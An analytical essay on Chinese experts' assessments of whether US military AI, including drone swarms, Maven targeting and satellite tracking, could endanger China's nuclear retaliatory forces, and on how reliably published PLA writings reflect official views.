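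China Brief also lists nuclear delivery vehicles, command systems and early-warning systems as targets for the swarms, citing both *PLA Daily* and a 2022 article on the militarization of AI by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun in the journal *Foreign Affairs Review*. It cites only the newspaper for the points about air defenses, striking first and unilateral destruction. The list of targets could come from either text, so it is unsafe to credit the whole argument to Zhang and Du, or to treat the two texts as independent warnings of the same danger.

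The argument about air defenses is sound but limited. Suppose the defenses around a missile base have time to fire at 40 drones and hit 90 percent of them. They stop 36, so four get through if the attacker sends 40, and 64 get through if it sends 100. Drones suit this tactic because they can be cheap. Huang quotes another Chinese analyst's figure of about $1,000 for a good one and says that one person can already direct several hundred.

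A $1,000 drone cannot fly to China's western silo fields, though, because Hami and Yumen are more than 1,500 km from the sea. Bombers, missiles or large drones would have to carry the small drones most of the way, unless agents had already smuggled them into China. These carriers are expensive and much scarcer than small drones, and Chinese air defenses could shoot at them before they released the swarm. The swarm would still have to find any launcher that had left its garrison.

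Command posts and radars are easier targets in some ways, because many of them stay in one place and a small explosive can wreck an antenna. Crews need an order to fire, so an attack on communications could reduce China's usable force without damaging a missile. If 60 warheads survived an attack but the crews for half of them could not receive orders, China would have 30 for its first reply. Some of the rest might become usable once engineers restored the links. Losing its early-warning radars would also make it harder for China to launch before the attack landed. The United States might bomb the same radars to protect its aircraft in a war over Taiwan, and the consequences could be serious even if it had no nuclear purpose.

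"Assured" is the hardest word to justify in the *PLA Daily* phrase. A swarm would almost certainly destroy some of China's nuclear forces, and a very large one might destroy many. But to be sure of the result in advance, the attacker would have to trust software that had never faced Chinese decoys and jamming in a war. Sending more drones would not remove the risk if they all ran the same recognition program and fell for the same decoys. Contrary to *PLA Daily*, Jia and Wang (2020) conclude in *The impact of artificial intelligence technology on the forms of war* that AI strengthens conventional deterrence and leaves stability based on nuclear weapons intact.

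### Why doubt might be enough

In an August 2018 report, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued, by Saalman's summary, that it is enough for AI to weaken the credibility of nuclear retaliation, without destroying the whole basis of the strategic contest between major powers. The university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) lists the report in English as *Uncertainties*.

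Chen and Zhu started from the idea that a nuclear power is safe only if its opponents do not dare to strike first. Better reconnaissance had already made China and Russia more worried that the United States would learn to track and lock on to their mobile launchers. Chen and Zhu added that uncrewed weapons, if stealthy enough and good enough at getting through defenses, would give an attacker a less risky and more effective way to strike. Leaders would feel more pressure to strike first, or would build more dangerous weapons to make up for lost deterrence. The race could push them into deploying unsafe AI systems.

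Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made a related point in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, an essay in a 2019 volume that Saalman edited for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Cai wrote that many conventional weapons can already take over some functions of nuclear ones. If those functions come to include destroying an enemy's missiles, an attacker could attempt this without using nuclear weapons. The same possibility worried the minority of Chinese experts in 2014.

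How much doubt would it take to undermine deterrence? In the simplest model, China deters an attack as long as

$$q \times L > G$$

where *G* is what the attacker expects to gain by disarming China, *L* is what it would lose in a Chinese retaliation, and *q* is the chance, in the attacker's own judgment, that China could retaliate. Suppose the loss is 100 times the gain, which may be too low if the loss includes American cities. China then deters the attack as long as *q* is above 1 percent. If AI lowered *q* from 90 percent to 50 percent, the credibility of China's retaliation would have fallen a great deal, and attacking would still make no sense.

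So weakening credibility is not enough by itself in peacetime, but it could matter much more in a crisis. If American leaders believed that China was about to use nuclear weapons anyway, they would compare retaliation by a damaged Chinese force with an attack by an intact one, rather than with peace. A strike that destroyed most of China's weapons might then look like the better choice. Chen and Zhu's argument is strongest in this situation, and it does not require the United States to expect a strike to work perfectly.

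A president would find it hard, though, to know how much to trust the system. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, the researcher Nikita Lalwani asks whether the president would accept a claim that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The system's certainty would be only one reason to believe the claim, and the president could not check it without attacking. The system's confidence would not reflect mistakes in the underlying data, such as a tunnel that no sensor has recorded.

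China can see new satellites and read budget requests for Maven, but it cannot know how far a future American president would trust the software. Chinese planners therefore have reason to act on a pessimistic guess. Chen and Zhu's report supports the claim that China may lose confidence in its deterrent, but it offers much less support for the claim that an American leader could be confident of disarming China.

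Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao of Shanghai International Studies University give a different reason for thinking that AI weakens deterrence. They argue in *The Trend of AI Adoption in US Military Strategy and Its Impact* (2024) that AI is hard to trace to its user and spreads easily. Deterrence depends on knowing whom to punish, so this is a problem if an anonymous cyberattack or a single drone does the damage. It is less of a problem for a disarming strike, because very few countries could attack hundreds of Chinese missile sites at once, and China would have little doubt about which one had done it.

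### Chen and Zhu's remedies

Chen and Zhu wrote that the instability AI causes is "not completely unsolvable" at the technical level. Their first example was to harden missile silos, which would threaten nobody. But hardening helps only as long as it keeps up with missile accuracy. Suppose an attacking missile has a circular error probable of two meters, and China strengthens a silo so that the missile has to land within two meters to destroy it, instead of three. The missile's chance of destroying the silo falls from 79 percent to 50 percent. If the attacker then halves the error to one meter, the chance rises to 94 percent.

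Chen and Zhu also suggested attacking the enemy's detection equipment. China could jam or destroy a radar satellite and move its launchers while the satellite was out of action. But the satellites are most useful to the attacker just before it strikes, so China would have to act in a crisis, when the United States might interpret an attack on its satellites as the start of a war. Chen and Zhu recognized that such measures could cause accidental escalation.

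Their other suggestions were strategic deception and adversarial networks, presumably the kind that generates convincing fakes. Deception is cheaper and less provocative, but it deters an attack only if the United States believes it has missed some launchers. If China hid 50 launchers so well that the United States did not know they existed, they would survive an attack but do nothing to prevent it. Decoys deter best when American analysts know that China uses them and cannot tell which launchers are real.

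Chen and Zhu also saw a benefit in better reconnaissance, which can give leaders more credible information when nuclear powers distrust each other and struggle to judge each other's intentions. AI could also help inspectors verify disarmament. But the same capability threatens the launchers. An image showing that China has kept its missiles in their garrisons would calm American leaders, but it would also show them where the missiles are. In July 2026, CISS was still asking, in *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI*, whether shorter decision cycles and more transparent military operations would strengthen stability or increase the risk of miscalculation.

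### Crises and arms races

Ding and Jiang argue that US military AI reduces both crisis stability and arms-race stability, two concepts from Cold War deterrence theory. Crisis stability is high when neither side has much to gain by launching a nuclear attack first. Arms-race stability is high when one side can add weapons without prompting the other to do the same.

Ding and Jiang's argument about crisis stability concerns a nuclear first strike, so it is not a direct prediction that conventional weapons will disarm China. On the offensive side, they say, AI improves the guidance, decision speed and endurance of the aircraft and missiles that carry US nuclear weapons. AI-enhanced surveillance may also make China's missile bases and missile submarines easier to find and destroy. On the defensive side, the Pentagon is using machine learning to help missile defenses detect and track incoming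 weapons and tell real ones from false ones. They give the example of Pathfinder, a system that analyzes data from the radars guarding North America and has proved able to detect and track small drones.

The two effects compound, so a modest change in each could halve the number of warheads that land in a Chinese retaliation. If one in ten of China's 620 warheads survived and half of those got through, 31 would land. If AI reduced both shares by 30 percent, only about 15 would.

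Even so, 15 nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe for the United States. Ding and Jiang show why the balance might move in America's favor, but not that it would move far enough to make an attack attractive, and they don't estimate either share. Their evidence on missile defense is particularly weak, since tracking a small drone is very different from picking out a warhead among decoys in space.

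The surveillance part of their argument also applies to conventional strike, because the United States could use the same information about a launcher's position to aim either kind of weapon. But a conventional weapon has to be aimed much more precisely, so surveillance good enough to tempt a nuclear attacker might still be too poor for a conventional one.

Ding and Jiang make a stronger case when they discuss mistakes. US policy requires a person to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they expect people under time pressure to rely on the software's advice. They cite Lavender, an Israeli system that picked out suspected militants in Gaza, whose operators said they did little more than approve its choices. They also warn that AI may misread an attack on equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. In a conventional war, for example, software that ranks weapons by flight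 time, distance and fuel could recommend a quick strike on a DF-26 missile launcher, and the operator could not tell from those criteria that the missile might be nuclear.

They also warn that AI may misjudge a tense situation because there is very little data on nuclear decisions to train it on. This is hard to reconcile with the first part of their case. If a lack of data makes AI unreliable in a nuclear crisis, it may also make AI unreliable at predicting where Chinese launchers will go in that crisis. The two points are consistent only if American leaders trust the system more than they should, which is close to Geist and Lohn's worry about a tracking system that nearly works.

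The arms-race argument applies whether or not the missiles can be found. Ding and Jiang, following the Chinese arms control scholar Li Bin, hold that countries build weapons in response to the threat they perceive, which may be larger than the real one. Governments used to calm such fears by letting each other count missiles and inspect bases, but software is harder to inspect. An air force can run it on ordinary computers and improve it within hours, and an inspector might not understand what the program could do. China would then have to plan for the worst case. Ding and Jiang add that private companies now develop much of the technology, so any agreement would have to bind many more participants than a missile treaty did.

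This account of how fear could drive a buildup is plausible, but AI is hard to separate from the other causes. Ding and Jiang present the DF-41, a truck-mobile intercontinental missile, as part of the response to American threats to China's second strike. The state television report they cite on the missile dates from November 2017, only seven months after the Pentagon set up Project Maven, so China must have begun developing the DF-41 for other reasons, such as missile defense and the growing accuracy of US weapons. AI may have strengthened the case for mobile missiles later.

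To reduce the danger, these analysts want China to build better AI-enabled forces, including early-warning and command systems that would give its leaders more time to decide. They also want international rules that keep people in control of nuclear weapons, and they suggest that China encourage nuclear powers to give up launching on warning. They propose that the United States and China agree not to use immature technology or to mount adversarial attacks on AI in nuclear systems.

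That last proposal could conflict with Chen and Zhu's advice, because fooling an American program that tracks nuclear launchers is one of the main ways China could protect them. If the agreement covered such a program, China would give up that defense. If it covered only the systems that control nuclear weapons, China could keep using decoys and fakes, but the two governments would have to agree on how to distinguish the two kinds of system. Zhu, Chen and two colleagues later reviewed competing proposals for governing military AI, including a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, in *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and concluded that no single approach would prevail in the short term.

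### Decisions in 90 seconds

Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research institute, wrote that the United States could cut a decision process that traditionally takes 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Their estimate reached the Western press in November 2026. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes it from a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies.

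The number appeared in a story about finding missiles, but the two researchers were writing about AI in US nuclear decision-making, specifically how quickly American leaders could understand a situation, compare their options and give an order. The number does not measure how long it takes to find a Chinese launcher or how often a satellite sees one.

Faster decisions would help an attacker that had already found its target. Suppose a truck is moving at 40 km/h and a nuclear missile launched from a submarine has a ten-minute flight. If the attacker takes 15 to 30 minutes to decide, the truck could be anywhere in an area of roughly 870 to 2,230 square kilometers by the time the missile arrives. If the decision takes 90 seconds, the area is about 185 square kilometers. Deciding faster would not help if the truck were in a tunnel that no sensor had identified, because the attacker would have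 no position to target.

The time saved may also matter less for a first strike than it seems to. Fifteen to 30 minutes is about how long an attacking missile takes to reach the United States, so a short deadline mainly affects a president responding to an attack. A president planning to strike first could think about it for days and would need to decide quickly only about targets that were about to move.

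Ding and Jiang cite a different figure that readers could easily confuse with this one. They report that a Carnegie Mellon University team working closely with the US military used space sensors, existing networks and AI to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. They use the figure to explain why commanders might hand more of their judgment to software. It is no better than the earlier one as evidence that the United States can find China's launchers.

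A US decision made in 90 seconds could still be dangerous for China. Suppose that China fired a conventional DF-26 at an air base during a war and US officials could not tell from sensor data whether its warhead was nuclear. With 20 minutes to decide, US leaders could wait for more data or take a call from Beijing. If they acted on the software's first assessment after 90 seconds, Chinese officials might not have had time to call. A hurried American response would endanger China even if every Chinese launcher were perfectly hidden.

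## Why do other Chinese analysts think the danger is limited?

Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University expect AI to make conventional forces much more effective but to leave nuclear forces about as safe as before. Their 2020 article starts from a modest view of the technology. They wrote that AI programs of the time sort data by finding correlations and do best at tasks with clear rules and easily scored results, such as playing Go or recognizing images. They criticized writers who concluded from a computer's victories over human Go champions that machines would soon think like generals.

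Jia and Wang call AI an "enabler", meaning that it improves the sensors, aircraft and missiles an army already has. For example, it can make drones cheap to use in large numbers, because an air force can copy a trained program, while each new fighter pilot needs about five years of training. A swarm of these drones has no central hub for an enemy to destroy. Jia and Wang expect swarms to be very good at striking command centers, air bases and radar stations, which neither the US nor the Chinese military can do without. Small drones can't replace a long-range radar, for instance, because they can't carry a large enough antenna or supply enough power. Each side could therefore cripple the other, and Jia and Wang think this would discourage both from starting a war.

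Jia and Wang argue that AI does little to change how many nuclear weapons survive an attack or how many of those get through missile defenses. Drones with conventional weapons cannot destroy hardened silos. Even if drones could carry nuclear warheads, their limited range would make them less effective than ballistic missiles. Drones would also struggle to find and destroy every launcher hidden in mountain tunnels in a large country's interior. Jia and Wang make a similar argument about submarines. For missile defense, drones would have to fly deep inland to hit a missile as it rises, and they are far too slow to hit a warhead later in its flight.

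A 2025 China Brief summary attributed the points about silos, range and terrain to "some experts", naming the journal but not the authors. All of these points are in Jia and Wang's 2020 article, so the phrase refers to two scholars writing together. The summary also does not make clear that Jia and Wang compared ballistic missiles with nuclear-armed drones, not conventionally armed ones.

### Silos and distance

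Jia and Wang give no calculation for their claim about silos, but it is right for small drones. If half a ton of explosive has to land within three meters to wreck a silo, five kilograms would have to explode within about 65 centimeters to produce the same pressure. Even then, the blast would be too brief and too narrow to do the same damage to a lid weighing many tons. But a large drone with a quarter-ton bomb would have to hit within about 2.4 meters, which is not much harder than what a cruise missile has to do.

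Jia and Wang leave missiles out of their argument. They explain in a footnote that missiles are strictly speaking unmanned weapons too, but that they are interested in machines that survive a mission and can be used again. They add that AI also improves missiles, especially cruise missiles, but don't consider what a better cruise missile could do to a silo. Some technical studies rate US cruise missiles about as lethal to China's silos as nuclear warheads, so a Chinese planner could accept everything Jia and Wang say about drones and still worry about the silos.

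Distance is a better argument. A drone flying at 300 km/h would take five hours to fly the 1,500 km from the sea to the nearest western silo field, and Chinese air defenses could shoot at it for most of the way. Elsewhere in their article, Jia and Wang point out that the MQ-9 and similar US drones are used against targets without air defenses. Distance is also a problem for US conventional cruise missiles. Stealth bombers could carry either weapon most of the way, but the attack would no longer be cheap.

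Jia and Wang accept that AI can help existing missile defense systems recognize their targets, but argue that this makes the interceptors neither cheaper nor more reliable. Their point about distance would not hold for interceptors in orbit, because satellites pass over a country's interior however large it is.

### Tunnels, and launchers that leave them

Jia and Wang also point out that software can process only the signals that sensors pick up, which is why tunnels protect launchers. Their example fits poorly because it concerns missiles in flight rather than launchers on the ground. They say US radars and infrared satellites would have trouble detecting Chinese hypersonic weapons.

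An attacker could still try to trap launchers by blocking the tunnel entrances. Suppose a tunnel complex has eight entrances and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of blocking each one. It would block all eight only 43 percent of the time (0.9^8), and a single entrance missing from its maps would leave the crew a way out. AI could help find entrances by comparing years of satellite images to spot heaps of excavated rock and new roads, so the tunnels' protection depends partly on how well China hid the digging.

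A launcher also has to come out of hiding to fire. Suppose it drives for 20 minutes to a launch site and needs another 10 to raise and fire its missile, so it is exposed for 30 minutes. Suppose also that the attacker has a weapon 1,000 km away and recognizes the launcher the first time a sensor passes over it. The table shows how often the weapon could arrive before the launch.

| Weapon's flight time | Time to plan the strike | Gap between sensor passes | Chance of arriving before the launch |
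|---|---|---|---|
| 68 minutes (subsonic cruise missile) | Any | Any | 0% |
| 10 minutes (hypersonic missile) | 30 minutes | Any | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 24 minutes | About 63% |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 100% |

These figures favor the attacker because they leave out the need to follow the truck and keep updating the missile in flight. But they show how Jia and Wang's case has weakened. Slow planning alone would save the launcher, but the Maven software has since made planning much faster, and the satellite tracking that US officials expect in 2027 may shorten the gaps between passes. If both work as intended, the launcher's survival will depend much more on whether the attacker has a fast missile within range.

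Jia and Wang do not discuss launchers that leave their tunnels early in a crisis and spend days on the road. Their crews could drive from one tunnel to another, but between tunnels they would have to rely on movement and disguise.

Jia and Wang also set a very demanding standard for the attacker, which has to find and destroy every launcher. An attack that destroyed 80 percent of China's 132 intercontinental missile trucks would fail by that standard. But it would leave China with 26, and a worried analyst would ask how many of their warheads could get through missile defenses. Jia and Wang argue persuasively that an attacker could not count on destroying everything, but they do much less to show that China's losses would stay small.

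### Fooling the software

Jia and Wang mention in a single sentence that deception and a lack of data would make it hard to track nuclear forces, a point they take from Geist and Lohn's RAND report. That report also recorded the opposite concern, that AI could weaken a country's ability to retaliate, and Zhu and colleagues cite it for that.

According to Yuan, other Chinese writers discuss specific forms of deception, such as hiding mobile launchers, altering their design, and "contaminating" a recognition program's training data. Zhu and colleagues add that a country could disguise military sites as civilian ones, and they ask how anyone would verify a ban on such tricks.

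China could contaminate the data without breaking into an American computer, because it decides when and how its launchers appear in the open, where US satellites can photograph them. A program learns what a launcher looks like from labeled pictures. If the launchers in those pictures always travel with the same escort vehicles, the program may come to rely on the escorts to identify launchers, and a missile brigade could leave the escorts behind in a war.

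An imperfect disguise can still cause trouble for an attacker. In the earlier example of 100 launchers among 100,000 similar trucks, a camera and a radar each flagged 95 percent of the launchers. If a disguise lowered this to 60 percent for each sensor, an attacker that required both sensors to agree would find only 36 launchers, down from 90. If it accepted a flag from either sensor, it would find 84, but its list would also include about 1,000 ordinary trucks, and it could use most of its weapons on them.

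China could not be sure the disguise worked. It could test the disguise on its own recognition software, but the American software might rely on different features, and US analysts who noticed the disguise could retrain their software. The United States can also combine more kinds of sensors than it could in 2020.

Chinese writers often describe these tricks as a danger to China's own AI. Yuan lists them among the problems of using AI in nuclear command systems. The *PLA Daily* article that warned about drone swarms also warned, according to China Brief, that an enemy could selectively reveal or hide information to mislead a program. If Chinese warning software is easy to fool in this way, American targeting software may be too. But Zhu and colleagues note that when a country protects its nuclear forces by deception or by attacking an enemy's sensors, its behavior becomes harder to predict.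 These defenses might therefore save more of China's launchers but also make a crisis more dangerous.

### Command posts and radars

Jia and Wang's two main conclusions partly conflict. If AI makes conventional weapons much better at destroying command centers and radar stations, then any that serve the nuclear force are also in more danger, and crews in intact tunnels might never receive an order to fire. This is the more worried analysts' best reply, because it holds even if Jia and Wang are right about nearly everything they say about silos, distance and tunnels.

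Jia and Wang recognize part of the problem. Near the end of the article, they warn that mixing nuclear and conventional forces could cause a war to escalate by accident, and that a country whose conventional forces were in decline might take risks with its nuclear ones. But they don't ask whether attacks on shared command systems could reduce the number of missiles China could fire. That depends on how many backup links the nuclear force has, which China does not publish.

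Jia and Wang's account of conventional deterrence has a similar gap. Two militaries that can cripple each other have good reason for restraint if each could still hit back after being struck first. But Jia and Wang say that today's conventional forces would have trouble doing so after losing their main bases and command centers. They suggest that swarms might be able to fight on without bases or command centers, but only in the long term. Until then, the side that struck first could gain a great deal, and radars and command posts would be among the first targets of such a strike.

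Jia and Wang also reason that as long as retaliation is secure, there is no need to worry about how AI affects leaders' strategic decisions. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace disagree. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, they argued that AI could make the nuclear world far more dangerous without undermining deterrence, by encouraging arms races and riskier nuclear postures and by leaving leaders dangerously little time to respond.

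### How confident are Chinese experts?

In their 2023 review, Zhu and colleagues describe a group of researchers who think others have overestimated the risk, since armed forces are slow to trust and adopt AI. They give the example of the US approval process, in which filing an application took two weeks, sharing the data needed for approval took six months, and getting other departments to agree took another six to twelve months. Software updates then added several more months.

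This argument is less convincing now that every US regional command uses Maven, though a president might still hesitate to trust its target list. Zhu and colleagues fairly criticize both sides of the debate for arguing mostly from theory, with little evidence about how military AI performs.

More recently, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University have questioned whether AI should be compared with nuclear weapons at all. *Overcoming the Nuclear Analogy Trap* (2025) argues that AI is a component of many products, spreads easily and creates risks that nobody can fully predict, whereas the dangers of nuclear technology are well understood. The paper is about how to govern AI. It mentions the fear that AI could weaken nuclear retaliation as one reason people make the comparison, but does not assess whether that fear is justified. It also recalls that many people doubted before 2022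 that AI would be transformative, which helps to place Jia and Wang's article in its time.

In May 2026, Yuan reported "general confidence" among Chinese experts that nuclear powers can maintain strategic stability. One reason Yuan gives is that current uses of AI are tentative and limited. The other is that nuclear powers protect their ability to retaliate by hardening their weapons, hiding them and keeping spares, which Yuan says reduces the danger from AI-enabled conventional strikes.

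It is unclear how reliable this finding is. Yuan cites no Chinese text for it and says in the same paragraph that specific Chinese views on AI and the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces are limited. Just before that, Yuan reports that Chinese analysts expect AI to greatly improve the ability to disarm a country with conventional weapons. According to Stanciuc, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the New York Times six months later that the risks weigh heavily in Beijing.

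An expert can believe both that AI threatens China's launchers and that enough of them will survive if China keeps adding tunnels, decoys and missiles. If so, much of the disagreement is about how much protection China needs and whether it can keep up with American sensors. Jia and Wang are more optimistic, since they expect no significant change in survivability for any great power, whatever the size of its arsenal.

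Jia and Wang point out that China had only about 290 warheads in 2019 and had never tried to match the United States or Russia. They take this as a sign that China was confident its weapons would survive. But China's arsenal was also small in the years before its first mobile intercontinental missile entered service, when its leaders were not confident at all. The stockpile has more than doubled since 2019. By Jia and Wang's logic, that should mean confidence has fallen, though Zhang argues that the size of the force has long followed Chinese leaders' judgments about who their main adversary is.

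Jia and Wang also say that a country with a reliable second strike does not need to be able to launch on warning, so it can give its leaders more time to decide. Horowitz (2026) argues similarly in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident nuclear powers are that they could retaliate, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that speed up escalation. China is nevertheless working on early-warning counterstrike. That suggests its planners are less confident than Jia and Wang, although the threat of a nuclear attack on its silos would be reason enough to pursue it.

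## How far do published writings show what the PLA believes?

The bodies that judge how much danger China's missiles are in, the Central Military Commission and the Rocket Force, keep secret any assessment they have made of AI and survivability. The Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA, has authority over nuclear weapons. In a nuclear war, its orders would most likely go straight to the launch units of the Rocket Force, the PLA branch that operates China's land-based missiles, according to a study that Saalman cites.

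Outside researchers have tried to get around this by surveying Chinese experts' public writings. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked journals and newspapers, as well as statements by senior officers. The table compares this study with five other surveys.

| Survey | What it covers | Period | Main result |
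|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 58 journal articles by PLA officers, defense engineers and academics | 2016–2020 | AI will undermine strategic stability |
| Su and Yuan | Translated extracts from articles, plus official papers | To 2023 | Experts are divided |
| China Brief | A selection of journal and newspaper articles | Mostly 2018–2025 | Broad concern, with an active debate |
| Saalman | Official papers, academic studies, technical and media reports | Mostly 2017–2025 | Many concerns, some optimism |
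| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles from PLA-linked publications | January 2024–July 2025 | Great interest in using AI, little discussion of escalation |
| New York Times, as reported by Stanciuc | More than 100 Chinese studies, plus interviews | "Recent", as of November 2026 | Military researchers fear that AI will expose China's missiles |

Only CSET applied a fixed set of questions to every article in a defined sample. Its researchers chose journal articles because they thought official plans were a poor guide to what China was doing. The experts they read believed that AI would undermine strategic stability, both in general and between China and the United States. These experts' most common arguments were that AI could cause miscalculation or escalation and reduce a country's ability to retaliate.

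This finding has limited relevance to hidden missiles. According to CSET, the experts' fears about the United States came mainly from an AI-enabled anti-ship missile, software that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks, and software for training and decision support. None of these is designed to find mobile missile launchers. CSET does mention a system that would track Chinese launchers autonomously, but only as an example in its advice to US military leaders, citing Geist and Lohn's RAND report.

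CSET later reviewed another 59 articles, published between 2020 and 2022, for *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which mostly covers the obstacles China faces in developing military AI. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* quotes the report's author, Bresnick, as finding that many Chinese defense experts feared rapid and uncontrollable escalation, possibly to nuclear war. *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), from CNA, another US research organization, reviews writing from 2017 to 2022 and comes closer to the question of survivability. Many of the writers it covers argued that China could no longer be confident that a fairly small nuclear force would deter an attack. But they were writing about several decades of new military technology, so the review can't show how much of their worry was about AI.

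RAND's result looks very different. Wang and colleagues found that PLA authors wrote a great deal about using AI to speed up their own kill chains and supply lines but paid little attention to the risk of escalation. Academics may worry more about stability than officers, who write about winning. Alternatively, military writers or their editors may have lost interest in the subject after 2022. Comparing the RAND and CSET surveys can't show which explanation is right, because they cover different authors and years and address different questions. RAND asked how the PLA wants to use AI and what could go wrong, and PLA authors writing on that subject have little reason to discuss whether American satellites can find a DF-41. They did list an enemy's use of AI against China among their concerns.

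PLA writing on kill chains may still be indirect evidence of its views on nuclear survivability. Major General Zeng Haiqing, for example, has written that intelligent combat systems can enable "instant kills". An officer who believes that AI will let China find and hit targets much faster has reason to think it will do the same for the United States. But Zeng was writing about combat in general, and an officer could easily expect AI to work well against ships or tanks and badly against missile trucks in mountain tunnels.

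### Overrating American AI

CSET found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate US military AI, and compared this to the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Some relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of what the United States would spend and deploy. Ding and Jiang later did much the same when they used a 2015 article to describe American ground sensors in 2025.

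CSET judged the Chinese estimates against public reporting. If secret US programs were more advanced than journalists knew, some of the estimates may have been more accurate than CSET could tell. The comparison is also dated, because CSET's sample ended in 2020, before Maven was in use at every US regional command and before the United States began launching the satellite network it now hopes will track ground vehicles. An estimate that wrongly credited the United States with such tools in 2019 may be roughly accurate by 2027.

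The overestimates make Chinese alarm weaker evidence that the missiles are in danger, but no less useful for predicting how China will behave, since planners who share a mistaken fear will still build more missiles and tunnels. CSET reports that Chinese experts frequently cited the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up research and investment in AI weapons.

### Borrowed arguments

Much of what Chinese authors write about AI and nuclear forces comes from Western publications. Saalman found that US systems featured prominently in papers by researchers at the Academy of Military Science, a state electronics conglomerate and several universities. Su and Yuan quote two PLA analysts whose list of nuclear uses for AI follows James Johnson's 2019 article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, which studied 140 Chinese articles, opens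 with a passage from one of them that describes American research plans and concludes that China "urgently needs to catch up".

Chinese authors cite RAND's 2018 warning about mobile launchers, and American researchers then survey Chinese writings to learn what China fears. Some of the fears they find may therefore repeat American analysis.

Repetition also makes a sample smaller than it looks. If half of 58 randomly chosen, independently written articles expressed some fear, the true share among all such articles would probably be within about 13 percentage points of half. If the 58 articles all repeated just 15 original analyses, the margin would be about 25 points. CSET's articles were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is harder to calculate and probably larger.

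The six surveys also share some sources, so they provide fewer than six separate readings of Chinese opinion. Saalman cites Chen and Zhu's 2018 report, as do Su and Yuan. Saalman also cites Jia and Wang's article, the source of the skeptical passage in China Brief.

An author who borrows from American research may still be sincere and well informed. An officer who has seen Chinese intelligence on American satellites can't publish it but can cite RAND freely. An outside reader couldn't tell that officer's article from one by a lecturer who had read only RAND.

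### Authority and motive

Chinese publications differ widely in how much they reveal about policy. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, explain that China bases its military strategy on an official "form of warfare" defined by PLA and party leaders. Under the current guidelines, this is still "informatized" warfare, or war built around information networks, although China's 2015 and 2019 defense white papers forecast a shift toward "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI plays a central part. Journal authors can speculate much more freely. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, quote one who predicted that *Star Wars* would "become a reality", and they say the writings they reviewed are not authoritative.

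The authority of *PLA Daily* articles is harder to judge. During the period RAND studied, the newspaper ran one or two articles a month on using AI to strengthen kill chains. Contributors ranged from members of an air defense brigade to staff of the National Defense University. A signed article shows that the editors considered a view acceptable and perhaps useful to spread. The 2021 warning about drone swarms was an opinion piece of this kind, so it is better evidence that the PLA tolerates the expression of this fear than that its nuclear planners share it. RAND's examples of contributors include no one from the Rocket Force, whose views on this question would matter most.

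Wang and colleagues warn that academic articles may not represent what the PLA does in practice, and they checked their findings against news reports of AI in use. In Russia, military writing and practice have differed. According to Puranen and Kukkola, Russian military writers came to see armed force as less central to war and argued that information would decide future conflicts. Meanwhile, the Russian military kept preparing for limited high-tech wars and nuclear deterrence, and in 2022 Russia launched a large conventional invasion of Ukraine.

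Authors may also have reasons to exaggerate. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* opens with a call to catch up from Wang Li of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state company that makes military electronics and would benefit from more spending on them. Others may exaggerate for diplomatic reasons. The extracts that Su and Yuan translate include two proposals for countries to agree not to attack one another's nuclear facilities with autonomous weapons. Anyone seeking support for such an agreement has good reason to stress how dangerous these attacks would be.

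The PLA also has reason not to let its officers explain in print how China's missiles might be found, because China's deterrent depends on the United States believing that some would survive. Su and Yuan observe that Chinese discussion of AI in nuclear command and control concentrates on other countries, whereas officials and analysts elsewhere also discuss their own. If the same caution applies to China's launchers, the best-informed PLA writers may be the least likely to publish about them.

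### Are the skeptics few, or do they write less?

Few skeptics have published. In their section on strategic stability, Su and Yuan quote four alarmed passages and three skeptical ones, but all three skeptical passages rest on the same two claims, about survival and missile defenses, that Jia and Wang made in 2020. The skeptical side of the published debate may consist largely of one article and others that agree with it. Su and Yuan chose the passages to illustrate each view, so the nearly even count does not show how common the views are.

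A small published minority could still be a majority of the experts. Someone who thinks AI threatens China's deterrent has an obvious article to write, while someone who thinks nothing much has changed may not bother. If *a* is the share of experts who are alarmed, and *w* is the chance that an expert of each kind publishes on the subject, the share of articles that are alarmed is

$$\frac{a \times w_{\text{alarmed}}}{a \times w_{\text{alarmed}} + (1-a) \times w_{\text{skeptical}}}$$

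If only 30 percent of experts were alarmed, but half of them published an article, compared with a tenth of the skeptics, about 68 percent of the articles would come from alarmed experts. If military censors instead kept most alarmed officers from publishing, the literature would make the PLA look less alarmed than it is.

Interviews can reach people who do not publish. Most of the experts Cunningham and Fravel met in 2014 were calm about US conventional strikes, despite the dozens of PLA journal articles the two also reviewed. This suggests that experts can be fairly calm even when there are many articles, as does the "general confidence" that Yuan reported in 2026.

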